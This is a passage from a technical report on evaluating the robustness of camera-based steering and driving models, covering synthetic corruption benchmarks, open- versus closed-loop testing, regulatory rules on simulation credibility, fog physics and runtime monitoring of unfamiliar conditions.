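| Clean | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| Motion blur | 0.270 | 0.403 |
| Darkness | 0.252 | 0.364 |
| Snow | 0.186 | 0.381 |
| Lost frames | 0.302 | 0.307 |
| Missing cameras | 0.315 | 0.327 |

The extra training recovered more than half of the loss for motion blur and snow. It did almost nothing for lost frames and missing cameras, because a missing image gives the model nothing to interpret.

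The model was trained on the same kinds of corruption used in this test. Real darkness was harder to handle, and a different detector trained on daytime images scored 0.387 by day but 0.085 at night. Adding artificial corruptions to its training raised the night score only to 0.125.

Hendrycks and Dietterich, as well as the RoboBEV team, advise against training on a benchmark's corruptions before testing on it. A manufacturer has good reason to train on fog, since the aim is a safer car. But if the same program generates the fog for both training and testing, a good result may only mean that the network has learned that program's fog. The test fog should come from a different program or from real recordings.

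RoboBEV also shows the ImageNet-C pattern. The detector Sparse4D scored 0.544 on clean images and DETR3D scored 0.422, but both averaged about 0.30 across the corruptions, so Sparse4D's higher clean score gave it almost no advantage on corrupted images.

### Missing frames and a tilted camera

RoboBEV simulates camera failure by removing two, four or five of the car's six cameras, and frame loss by dropping frames with a probability of two, four or five in six. Xie and colleagues chose these severities so that performance would suffer but not collapse. This makes them suitable for comparing models, but they do not show how often a car's cameras fail in these ways.

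Models that use earlier frames can partly fill the gaps, depending on how they use those frames. SOLOFusion, which combines a short and a long history, kept 71% of its clean score with missing cameras and 64% with lost frames. It kept 65% and 56% with the short history alone, and 65% and 51% with the long history alone. Hiding part of the input during an early stage of training, so that the model learns to work from incomplete images, raised another model's score with missing cameras from 0.235 to 0.276.

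These models look for objects with six cameras, while many steering networks rely on one or two that face forward. If a car's only front camera fails, the car can steer only from memory, and for a second or two at most. Independent frame losses are also less severe than those from a loose connector, which may remove every frame for several seconds. If a camera running at 20 frames a second loses five frames in six at random, any given run of ten frames has a 16% chance of being missing entirely, and at 130 km/h the car covers 18 metres in that half second.

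UN Regulation 171 requires a driver assistance system to be able to detect a failed sensor, so a useful test for missing camera images would record how long the system takes to detect the failure and warn the driver, rather than how well it steers.

A camera can also shift position while still working. Aarya (2023), in *Towards Increasing the Robustness of Predictive Steering-Control Autonomous Navigation Systems*, studied how the image tilts when one wheel drops into a pothole. He built three-dimensional models of 600 real potholes, found a mean depth of 61.7 millimetres, and calculated a camera tilt of 3.97 degrees for a car the size of a Toyota Corolla. He then tilted images from Audi and Honda recordings to match. To correct for the tilt, he adapted *AutoJoin* (2022), in which a network learns to restore a corrupted image and predict the steering angle at the same time. Aarya kept only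 the steering part of the training goal, and the error settled at about 2.3%.

The tilt is probably too large, because the formula uses twice the mean depth. Using the mean depth itself would give about 2 degrees. Aarya also treats the car as a rigid body and acknowledges that a real suspension would soften the movement. At 130 km/h a wheel crosses a half-metre pothole in 14 milliseconds, less than the 50 milliseconds between frames at 20 frames a second, although the body may rock for longer.

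The reference angle is a bigger problem, because it is the steering network's own output on the untilted image. A network that would leave the road without the pothole is scored as having no error if it steers the same way with the pothole. The 2.3% therefore measures consistency. Comparing the output with a recorded human angle or a surveyed lane centre would show whether the steering was also correct.

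### Newer driving models

Since 2025, some researchers have turned to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these models on DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. The models answered the questions with clean images, with images corrupted in 15 ways, and with no images. Their answers scored about as well with no images as with clean ones. The models often made up plausible answers from general knowledge or the wording of the question, and they mentioned that an image was damaged only when asked about it.

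The data is part of the explanation. In the older question set the team started from, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's next movement, so a model could score well by always choosing it. The team rebalanced the answers for DriveBench.

Steering tests are open to the same mistake as question-answering tests. Most motorway driving is nearly straight, so a network that always outputs zero has a small average error, and corrupting the images cannot make it worse. An easy check is to run the steering network on blank images. If its score barely falls, the test is a poor measure of how well the network perceives the road.

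*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies models with at most ten billion parameters, small enough to plausibly run in a car. Besides accuracy, it examines calibration under corruption, meaning whether a model that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Calibration matters for any car that hands back control when confidence drops, because a model whose confidence stays high in fog will not trigger the handover.

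Other vision-language models output a path, so researchers can measure the error in metres. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports results for several corruptions at three severities. For one model, the average distance from the recorded path was 0.39 metres on clean images and in easy darkness, 0.40 in medium darkness and 0.91 in hard darkness. The collision rate stayed at 0.14% through the first two levels and rose to 0.46% at the third. The average error over the three levels, 0.57 metres, is not close to the error at any of them. An engineer setting a limit on when the system may operate needs to know where between medium and hard darkness the model breaks down, which requires testing at more than three levels.

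The same work proposes adapting the model to each corruption shortly before use, which halved its corruption score for path error on average. The adaptation uses part of the test data, so a car that drives into a fog bank would first need to collect suitable images, and would steer with the unadapted model until then.

A planner can also cope with bad camera images by using information from outside the live camera feed. *PriorEye* (2026) describes a planner that looks up stored images of the car's location. The researchers applied five artificial corruptions to the camera images, and even with mild ones, such as fingerprints on the lens, its performance fell notably less than that of the comparison models. When they corrupted the stored images instead, the full version lost 6.8% of its performance, and a version with only one of its two kinds of memory lost 19.6%. A dirty lens does not affect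 stored images, but they do not show changes made since they were recorded, such as new roadworks.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) is the closest recent resource for testing lane-keeping networks that take in video. The dataset contains ten clean clips from a forward-facing camera, each about 4.3 seconds long, and 600 corrupted versions covering 12 types of corruption at five severities. Each corruption lasts for the whole clip, as a dirty lens or a rain shower would, and the dataset includes the settings used, so other laboratories can reproduce the corruptions. Aher tested a baseline model that estimates how badly a clip is degraded, but not a steering network. The model's estimates correlated only weakly with the true values (0.34, where 1 would be perfect). It did well on underexposed clips (0.77) and failed on sensor noise (−0.16).

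Researchers could run a steering network on these clips, but the 600 versions show the same ten stretches of road, which Aher filmed in Michigan on two days in April 2026. Only one stretch is on a freeway. Each corruption at each severity has only ten independent clips, so even if a network handled all ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate on such stretches would be about a quarter.

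## From a steering error to a lane departure

If a steering network turns too far left on one of Aher's recorded clips, the next frame still shows the road from where the human driver took the car. This is called an open-loop test, because the network's output does not move the car. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on a road, the output moves the car and so changes the next image. Papers on software testing often call the two offline and online testing. Most corruption scores come from open-loop tests, but the approval rules concern where the car goes.

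### One error, two outcomes

A wrong steering angle turns the car slightly, the new heading carries it sideways, and the drift grows with every frame in which the error recurs. But a network that recognises that the car is off-centre steers back, correcting an error that an open-loop test would count in full.

Take a car with a wheelbase of 2.9 metres at 100 km/h (27.78 m/s). Its network steers 0.1 degrees (0.001745 radians) too far left at the road wheels, or about 1.5 degrees at a steering wheel geared 15 to 1. The lateral acceleration is the speed squared times the angle, divided by the wheelbase:

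27.78² × 0.001745 / 2.9 ≈ 0.46 m/s²

The car starts in the centre of its lane, with the same 0.8 metres on each side as in the earlier lane-keeping example. Under constant acceleration a, it moves ½at² sideways in t seconds and reaches the line after

t = √(2 × 0.8 / 0.46) ≈ 1.9 seconds

By then the vehicle has travelled about 52 metres. Its lateral acceleration is less than a sixth of the 3 m/s² limit for assisted steering, so it would pass a check on cornering force.

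If the error instead changes sign every 0.2 seconds, its average size is still 0.1 degrees, so the mean absolute error is the same as for the constant error. But each push to the left cancels one to the right. If the first push lasts only 0.1 seconds, the car wobbles by about half a centimetre. If it lasts the full 0.2 seconds, the car keeps a slight heading to the left and takes about 17 seconds to reach the line. If the sign is random in each 0.2-second interval, the car is typically about a third of a metre off-centre after two seconds, compared with 0.93 metres for the constant error.

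The calculation simplifies several things:

- The road is straight, level and windless, and the car starts parallel to the lane.
- The wheels take up the wrong angle instantly.
- The tyres do not slip. At 100 km/h many real cars turn only about half as sharply as the formula predicts, and the crossing then takes 2.6 seconds.
- Neither the network nor the driver reacts.

The last simplification matters most. Suppose the network smoothly steers back by 0.25 degrees for every metre the car is off-centre. With the constant error of 0.1 degrees, the car settles 0.4 metres to the left, where the correction cancels the error. If the network steers back by only 0.1 degrees per metre, they cancel one metre off-centre, and the car crosses the line before it gets that far. Recordings of a well-driven car are of little use for measuring this correction, because the car is almost always near the centre.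 The lane-centre test that Goff and colleagues used on openpilot therefore starts the car slightly out of position and checks whether it returns.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) does the calculation in reverse, using the lane width to find the largest tolerable steering error. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the researchers added a steering bias until laps on a highway began to leave the lane. From this they estimated that a systematic error lasts 1.85 seconds before the network's own driving corrects it, and they reused that figure on a second road. Their simulated car is 2.16 metres wide including its mirrors, which leaves 0.67 metres on each side. With that margin and the wheelbase above, the largest tolerable constant error is about 0.08 degrees at 100 km/h and 0.34 degrees at 50 km/h. A steering network can therefore be tested against a limit derived from the lane.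 However, the 1.85-second estimate applies to one network in one simulator, and a developer would have to measure it again for any other.

### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator. They compared each network's open-loop error with the share of 25 trips it completed in an unfamiliar town and weather. An automated expert controlled the speed, so only the steering varied. For the better half of the networks, the correlation between mean squared error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

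When the recordings also included two cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right, the correlation rose to 0.77. Those cameras show roughly the view from a car that has strayed, so the score also covers steering corrections. A cruder score that checks only whether the network steers left, right or straight reached 0.65 with the front camera alone. Adding up errors over consecutive frames did not help, although the worked example suggests it should. A likely reason is that the sum describes where the car would go if the network never reacted.

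Two of the networks had similar open-loop errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, ran three networks from the Udacity competition through 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed the open-loop test if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The results of the two tests differed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed open-loop and failed closed-loop. In one case, the error was below 1 degree in every frame and the car still strayed more than 1.5 metres.

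The pass mark of 2.5 degrees accounts for some of this. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it from a car that ends up a metre off-centre after 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That assumes the car moves off in a straight line at that angle, but a steering error bends the path, and by the formula above about 0.7 degrees at the road wheels would be enough. They report that halving the pass mark still left many disagreements, but 1.25 degrees is also too lenient. The networks also drove badly, failing 224 of 270 closed-loop runs, so the experiment cannot show how well open-loop scores rank good networks. It does support using open-loop scores to reject a network, since 74 of the 76 open-loop failures also failed closed-loop.

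Open-loop error is no better a guide to driving performance for newer models. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a more recent design on longer routes with traffic. They gave each variant a driving score, calculated by multiplying the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Two of the best open-loop metrics from 2018 had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score. Aich and colleagues reached 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in frames where the network was uncertain, which they measured by switching off random parts of the network several times and comparing the outputs. That correlation still leaves about half of the variation in driving score unexplained.

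Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for models that plan a path. Across seven models, average distance from the recorded path had a correlation of −0.36 with driving score. The negative sign is expected, since less error should mean better driving, but with seven models a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. The NAVSIM benchmark simulates the next four seconds of a planned path and checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Its score correlated much more strongly with the driving score, at 0.90 across eight models.

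Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score and collision avoidance only 0.45, partly because the closed-loop benchmark penalises slow driving. The model that did best at avoiding collisions and staying on the road ranked fifth of eight. A high correlation with this driving score is therefore weak evidence about lane keeping.

### Closed-loop benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks differ in how far the car's actions affect what it sees next. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the first version of NAVSIM misses compounding errors, because the model plans only once, from the human driver's position. The second version adds synthetic images from positions the car might have reached. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies Bench2Drive as fully closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions determine what it sees next.

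Bench2Drive consists of 220 short routes in CARLA. In Wang and colleagues' list, the best model has a driving score of 89 out of 100 and completes 70% of the routes without an infraction. UniAD, a well-known model from 2023, scores 46.

*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that part of a closed-loop score may come from the benchmark's own software. The default controller, which converts a planned path into steering commands, sometimes replaces the model's steering angle with the angle towards the next point on the route. This returns the car to the route when the model would not have, which hides the accumulation of errors that the test is meant to reveal. A baseline that only holds a constant speed scored 48.57. The controller helps some models far more than others, so their scores are not comparable. Authorities reviewing closed-loop results should therefore check whether the steering came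 from the model or the controller.

Other benchmarks reconstruct real streets from recordings and render them from wherever the car has moved. Gao and colleagues ran the production openpilot model on three of these benchmarks. In one, AlpaSim, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. This matters less for staying in a lane than for merging.

### Driving on corrupted images

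Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, let DAVE-2 drive while a program altered every camera frame. They used two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with ten roads and five severities for each alteration. These are some of the shares of runs that the car completed:

| Alteration | Udacity | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
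| None | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 98% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Shifted image | 20% | 64% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |

Noise changes from frame to frame, while a shifted image causes the network to make steering errors in the same direction all the time. The results fit the worked example, in which a persistent error does far more harm than an alternating one. The comparison is loose because the researchers set the severities by eye. A closed-loop test also avoids having to choose a correct angle for a shifted image, since the lane is the reference.

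A car can count towards the completion rate even if it steers poorly. Under noise in the Udacity simulator, the cars that finished had 44.8% jitter (sideways movement), compared with 2.8% on clean images. Training on altered images reduced failures in the simulator's own fog from 12 roads to 6, but more than doubled jitter in clear weather.

The large gaps between the two simulators make it unsafe to rely on either alone. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the cars move, since Udacity models wheel friction while Donkey Car shifts the car's position directly.

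*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) extends the test program with effects that persist over time, such as raindrops that drift across the lens. The program raises the severity until the car fails, then records the time to failure and the average and largest distance from the lane centre. The most severe level lies just below the point at which three people could no longer tell from the image how to drive. For a manufacturer, the severity at which the car first leaves its lane is more useful than an average over all severities, because it suggests where to set a system boundary.

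In physical tests, too, a larger output error does not always lead to a larger offset on the road. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports a mean squared error of 2.66 and an average offset of 0.35 for one alteration, and an error of 0.65 and an offset of 1.27 for another. The averages probably cover different severities, so they do not show which alteration is more dangerous.

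A few recent tests run larger models on corrupted images in closed loop. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) applied the strongest Gaussian noise to ten Bench2Drive routes. TransFuser++ collided on seven routes without adaptation and on four when it was adapted during the drive. Chance could easily produce a difference of three routes. Also, where the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest driving score after adaptation.

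*Fail2Drive* (2026) has a better design for measuring the effect of a distribution shift. It pairs each altered route with an unaltered one at the same place. *BLUE* (2026) reports 100 such pairs, with the same road geometry and traffic on both routes, and one of the four categories tests steering under visual changes. If the car fails only on the altered route, the alteration is the likely cause. The same pairing would work for a motorway bend with and without fog.

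### Measures that match the rules

The lane-keeping rules in UN Regulation 171 and the draft of China's Level 2 standard both depend on whether the car crosses a lane marking. The measure closest to these rules is the smallest distance between the outer edge of a tyre and the line during a run. The average distance from the lane centre does not fit them, because a car that averages 10 centimetres from the centre may still cross the line once.

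| Measure | Relation to the rules |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance from tyre to line | Shows directly whether the car crossed |
| Lateral acceleration and jerk | Regulation 171 limits both, but a car can leave its lane within the limits |
| Time to line crossing | Supports a claim that the driver can still correct the error |
| Interventions per kilometre | Useful for monitoring, but depends on the person who intervenes |
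| Driving score or route completion | Mixes steering with speed, traffic lights and other matters |

Time to line crossing is usually calculated as the remaining distance to the line divided by the sideways speed. In the worked example, after one second the car has moved 0.23 metres sideways and is drifting at 0.46 m/s, so this method gives 1.2 seconds. But the car crosses the line in another 0.9 seconds, because it is still accelerating sideways.

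If a safety driver prevents a crossing by taking over 10 centimetres before the line, the log shows no lane departure. To count such a case properly, the team has to simulate what the car would have done without the driver. Intervention counts also depend on the driver, so a network looks worse with a cautious driver who takes over early than with a relaxed driver.

For instance, a manufacturer could report that no tyre came within 0.2 metres of the line in 300 independent runs at 100 km/h and 150 metres' visibility. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs in which a tyre comes that close would be 1%.

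## Whether artificial corruption and simulation stand for real conditions

If the 150 metres of visibility in those 300 runs is a simulator setting, the 1% bound applies only to the simulator's fog. To draw any conclusion about a foggy motorway, the manufacturer has to infer that a system that copes with synthetic fog will also cope with real fog. This inference is sound only if the artificial images affect the network as real ones would, the severity matches something measurable on a road, such as visibility in metres, and the tests include the conditions the car will meet.

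### What happened in real rain, snow and darkness

An early test of the inference concerned object detectors, networks that find things such as cars and people in an image and draw boxes around them. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to three standard image collections. A widely used detector kept about 60% of its clean score on simple everyday photographs, but only 33% on street scenes, which contain many small objects.

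The team then used BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving videos recorded in different weather and at different times of day. They trained detectors on clear or daytime images only and tested them on rain, snow and night images. They concluded that better performance on the synthetic corruptions was associated with greater robustness to natural ones, including rain, snow and fog. They also mention an earlier experiment in which adding synthetic rain to the training images improved detection in real rain.

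This conclusion is less well supported for fog. The rain, snow and darkness were real, but the fog came from Foggy Cityscapes, a data set made by adding computed fog to clear street scenes. Its makers took great care over realism, but comparing two kinds of artificial fog cannot show how a detector behaves in natural fog.

The result also concerns comparisons between models, so it supports choosing the network with the better corruption score when a team has several candidates. An approval authority assesses one network and needs to know how often it will fail in fog. A correlation between two sets of scores doesn't give that failure rate.

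In 2020, Taori and colleagues reported the less encouraging result that robustness to synthetic changes did not reliably carry over to natural ones. The two findings can both be right, because a snow filter partly resembles snow, so progress on one may well help with the other, while many natural shifts, such as a different country's road markings, resemble none of the filters.

Later work on driving is similarly mixed. In the RoboBEV tests described earlier, corruption training closed about 42% of one detector's performance gap between clean images and artificial darkness. For another detector, it closed only about 13% of the gap between day and real night. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but an engineer who had seen only the first figure would have greatly overestimated the benefit at night. Lambertenghi and colleagues found gains in simulated fog after training on altered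 images, which is evidence of transfer from one artificial fog to another but not to real fog.

### An image that looks right

People tend to judge synthetic weather by eye, which is a poor test because a network may rely on details that people ignore. Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors became much more robust when the training set included images repainted with the textures of random paintings. The likely explanation is that ordinary training makes networks depend heavily on texture. A rendered road with slightly wrong asphalt could therefore look real to people and still change the steering. Crude, unrealistic fog might be good enough if the network responds to it as it does to real fog.

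A filter that simulates low sun by painting a white streak over a normal recording, for example, leaves out the camera's reaction to the glare. When the sun enters the picture, a real camera usually shortens its exposure, so worn paint in the shade becomes darker and noisier. The filtered picture stays well exposed outside the streak, so the network can still read the paint on either side.

Rendering the whole scene avoids this if the simulator models the camera as well as the road. Video from a generative model may instead show a convincing wet evening but shift a lane line by 20 centimetres, so that the recorded steering is no longer correct. A team should compare the lane-line positions in the generated images with the original survey for every clip it uses as evidence.

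### Fog in metres

If a laboratory reports that a network copes with fog up to "severity 3", the manufacturer cannot put this in an approval file, because the file has to state a visibility distance.

If the fog follows the physical model from the stop-sign example, in which the light reaching the camera falls exponentially with distance, visibility is roughly 3 divided by the attenuation coefficient, the rate at which fog removes light per metre. Foggy Cityscapes uses coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The fog results from Michaelis and colleagues therefore extend only down to 150 metres, where the lane-keeping requirement in the earlier example also stops.

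Many filters simply blend every pixel with grey by the same amount. Here is how that compares with fog of uniform density:

| Distance ahead | Light left at 300 m visibility | At 150 m | At 50 m | Filter that replaces half of every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 90% | 82% | 55% | 50% |
| 30 m | 74% | 55% | 17% | 50% |
| 54 m | 58% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| 100 m | 37% | 14% | 0.2% | 50% |

The filter does not match fog of any one visibility, because it is harsher than thick fog close to the car and milder than light fog at 100 metres. A network that steers mainly by the nearest lane markings may therefore perform worse under the filter than in real fog, while one that needs to see a bend coming may perform much better.

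Aher's DRIVE-C data set illustrates the problem with abstract severities. Its five levels run from 0.08 to 0.75 on a scale shared by all 12 corruptions, so fog and JPEG compression get the same numbers. If 0.55 meant that fog had removed 55% of the light, the visibility would be 75 metres for paint 20 metres ahead and about 200 metres for paint 54 metres ahead. The published settings help, but the recordings have no lidar or stereo data, so a researcher would have to estimate the distance to each car and tree. Distances to the road surface are easier to estimate, since on a level road they can be calculated from the camera's height and a pixel's position below the horizon.

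Even a correct formula describes uniform fog. Real fog comes in banks, leaves droplets on the windscreen and glows in the car's own headlights at night. A fog chamber, a hall where nozzles fill the air with droplets, reproduces some of these effects, and engineers can measure the visibility inside. The hall is too short for a car to drive at 130 km/h, so it is more useful for checking the synthetic images than for testing the steering.

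### Starting from how the camera works

A list of corruptions includes only the conditions that the people who wrote it thought of. Engineers from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and other companies tried a different starting point in the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver 2.0* (2021), which covers Levels 3 to 5 on limited-access highways.

They object to relying on distance driven because a hazard absent from the test drives could still appear after release. In their view, building scenarios from stored traffic data does not solve this, because the database's contents still depend on how much data was collected. Data consisting only of images and vehicle paths may also leave out the things that make an automated car misread its surroundings.

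Their alternative rests on the idea that a car can meet an unlimited number of situations, but the physical principles it uses to handle them are limited in number. They divide driving into perception, judgement and operation, and look for the principles behind each. For perception, this means asking how a sensor can fail to deliver a usable signal:

- For a camera, something blocks part of the image, something between the camera and the object lowers the contrast, or too much light saturates the picture.
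- For a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, the returning signal weakens or noise hides it.
- For a radar, the causes include reflections from the road surface and large differences in signal strength.

A list of filters treats fog as one entry with five levels. An engineer could instead start from how fog affects each sensor. Droplets scatter light between the lane paint and the camera lens, so contrast falls with distance. They also weaken a lidar's pulse and send part of it straight back, but they barely affect a car's radar. One physical variable, the density of the fog, therefore sets the conditions for all three sensors, and a roadside instrument can measure it.

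Working from the physics of contrast also identifies conditions that a list might omit. Smoke, dust and the spray behind a lorry lower contrast in much the same way as fog. Airborne dust was among the conditions in the American crashes that led to the investigation of Tesla's FSD, and an engineer using this method would have had a reason to test for it.

Sensor physics does not account for every failure, though. The camera can take a sharp, well-exposed picture of a tar seam that resembles a lane line, or of yellow roadworks lines over white ones, and the failure then arises in the network. Nobody has a short list of principles for how a network with millions of parameters can misread a good image. For a steering network, the Japanese approach is a sound basis for testing weather and light, but unfamiliar roads need other methods.

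### What regulators require of a simulation

Regulators use credibility assessment to decide when a simulated result counts. The rules for driver assistance, in Annex 5 of UN Regulation 171, are nearly the same as those for automated driving systems (ADS), in Annex III, Part 4 of the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426. Under both, a simulation is judged by its capability, accuracy, correctness and fitness for purpose, and by the training its users need. The rules differ mainly in how binding they are, because most of the UN annex is worded as what a manufacturer "should" do, while the Commission's rules use "shall".

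The manufacturer describes the toolchain's purpose, assumptions and known limitations, and lists the scenarios used to validate it. The depth of the examination depends on how much the simulated results influence the system and how serious a wrong decision would be, an idea borrowed from ISO 26262.

To check a simulation against physical tests, the manufacturer picks measures, such as detection rate or the car's position over time, and compares the virtual values with the real ones. It can do this separately for the weather model, the camera model and the vehicle model, or for all of them together. Neither annex sets a tolerance, so the manufacturer has to justify its own as acceptable for the test objective.

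**Uncertainty.** The team estimates how uncertain the model's inputs, parameters and structure are, then works out how far these uncertainties could move the result. It has to add a safety margin where the result is uncertain. It should also separate natural variation from ignorance, because more measurement reduces only ignorance. For example, the wetness of a road varies naturally from evening to evening, but the team could learn more about how much light the greasy film on customers' windscreens scatters by measuring a few hundred cars.

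**Limits on replacing physical tests.** Under the European rules for ADS, the assessment sets the limits within which the manufacturer may use the virtual tool, and the authority may run its own physical tests. Under Regulation 171, an assessor who finds that virtual and physical results do not match may have either kind of test repeated, and the manufacturer must explain the deviation. Virtual testing does not replace the authority's track tests and public-road drives.

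The UN rules for ADS, which include Regulation 185, also apply the credibility requirement to track and real-world tests, according to Connected Automated Driving. This is useful because sprinklers on a test track also only imitate rain, and may leave the sky bright and the windscreen unusually clean. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance document covers credibility frameworks for simulation but adds no obligations.

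These rules are effective at making manufacturers document their assumptions, but they do less to ensure that the tolerance is reasonable, because the manufacturer seeking approval also proposes it. An authority can reject the manufacturer's justification, but it needs staff who can judge what tolerance is reasonable for a camera model. The European rules also bar the authority from substituting its own judgement of the simulation team's experience for the manufacturer's.

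### A simulated evening with low sun

In the earlier example, a car is on a two-lane road just after rain, with the sun straight ahead, and the manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that it keeps its lane. This simulation would deserve the full assessment because a lane departure towards oncoming traffic can kill.

The scope could be wet two-lane roads at up to 80 km/h, with the sun between 3 and 10 degrees above the horizon. The team can check some of the physics by calculation. Still water reflects about 58% of the light from a sun 5 degrees high, 35% at 10 degrees and 6% at 30 degrees. With the camera 1.3 metres above a level road, the mirror image of a sun at 5 degrees would lie about 15 metres ahead, and rough asphalt stretches it into a streak. A simulator that renders much the same streak at 5 and 10 degrees has an error. The team can also photograph real streaks from a parked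 car and compare the raw sensor values with the rendered ones before running any network.

The team then compares the simulator with real driving. In an invented example, it drives 30 passes on different roads with a safety driver and rebuilds each one in the simulator with the same sun, paint and starting position. It must not use the passes on which it tuned the simulator's brightness, because they would make the simulator look more accurate than it is. For each pair, the team records the largest error in the network's path. Suppose the real error is on average 0.05 metres larger than the simulated one, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.06 metres across pairs.

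If the differences follow a bell curve, statistical tables for 30 pairs give a multiplier of 2.22 for a margin that covers 95% of scenes with 95% confidence:

0.05 + 2.22 × 0.06 ≈ 0.18 metres

With the earlier limit of 0.4 metres, the pass mark in the simulator becomes 0.22 metres. A network that reaches 0.3 metres in simulated glare fails, although the real car might have stayed within the limit. An imperfect simulator can cause unnecessary failures like this, and the team can reduce them by improving the camera model.

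A high correlation between simulated and real errors would not be enough, because the simulator could still underestimate the errors. If the real errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres and the simulated errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, the correlation is 1. With a limit of 0.4 metres, all three simulated runs pass, but one of the real cars exceeds the limit by 0.2 metres.

The bell curve is the most worrying assumption because the dangerous scenes are the ones in which the simulator is badly wrong. Without it, the 30 pairs support much less. Even if there is no pair in which the simulated car passes and the real one fails, the 95% upper bound on the share of such scenes is about 10%. Only more real passes can lower that bound, since another million hours of simulation would repeat the simulator's errors.

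The team can choose passes through the scenes where the simulated car comes closest to the line. These are the most informative because a small difference between the simulated and real car there changes the test result. The team could also drive a deliberately weakened version of the network, with a safety driver ready, so that both cars leave the lane often enough to compare.

The result applies to a specific camera, windscreen and range of speeds, with the sun between 3 and 10 degrees above the horizon. Regulation 171 lets a manufacturer reuse documentation from earlier credibility assessments, which is reasonable for the models of the tyres or steering motor but riskier for the simulated images. A retrained network may react to a feature of the rendered asphalt that the old one ignored, in which case the agreement measured between simulated and real passes with the old network no longer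 holds. A manufacturer that retrains every few months would need to repeat at least some of the real passes each time, and in July that will mean a long wait for a suitable evening.

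## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and monitoring vehicles in service

Manufacturers cannot test every combination of weather and light that their customers will drive in. Engineers can add software that checks during the drive whether conditions resemble those in the tests, so that the car can warn its driver or stop if they do not. Manufacturers also have to monitor the whole fleet after sale, because roads change, cameras age and a retrained network may steer differently from the old one.

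### Outside the ODD, or unfamiliar inside it

If the operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system (ADS) excludes snow, the vehicle is leaving its ODD when snow starts to settle and must hand over control or stop. This applies even if the training images included Norwegian winters and the car is still in the middle of its lane, because the manufacturer's safety case does not cover snow.

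Suppose the ODD includes every motorway in a country, and the road authority tries out orange lane lines on one of them. The road, weather and speed are all within the ODD, so the manufacturer has claimed that the vehicle can drive there, but the training images contain no orange lines.

Engineers can choose a sensor for snow in advance because the manufacturer lists snow as an excluded condition, but no list includes orange lines. A detector for unlisted conditions can only compare the current image with the training images and flag a large difference. It would detect snow poorly in a system trained on Norwegian winters, because the training images would already include snow. A driver assistance system also needs both kinds of check, because under UN Regulation 171 it should aim to detect its system boundaries.

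### Measuring rain, light and a dirty lens

The simplest method is to measure conditions directly. A typical rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen at an angle where dry glass reflects nearly all of it. Raindrops let some of the light escape, and the sensor measures the loss. A light sensor detects darkness, and a map gives the type of road. Software can detect dirt on the lens by finding a patch of the image that stays the same while the rest changes.

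These measurements are useful only to the extent that they track the hazard. The rain sensor measures water on the glass, but the danger in the earlier low-sun example is the film of water on the asphalt, which can remain long after the rain has stopped.

Judging image quality from the image itself is harder. The baseline model that Aher ran on the DRIVE-C clips gave clean clips an average health rating of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and corrupted ones 0.28. Because the gap is so small, an alarm threshold that catches most corrupted clips would probably flag many clean ones too. In low light, the average rating rose from 0.43 at the mildest severity to 0.46 at the middle one, then fell to 0.17 at the strongest. For a defocused lens, the correlation between rating and severity was only 0.12.

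### Comparing the image with the training data

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. If its training images show only normal driving, it should rebuild normal scenes well and strange ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.

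Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this error to predict when a steering network would crash or leave the road. They recorded ten laps on each of three tracks in the Udacity simulator and trained several autoencoders on the images. They fitted a statistical curve to the errors from normal driving and set the alarm threshold so that only 5% or 1% of normal errors should exceed it. They averaged the error over several frames so that one odd frame would not cause an alarm.

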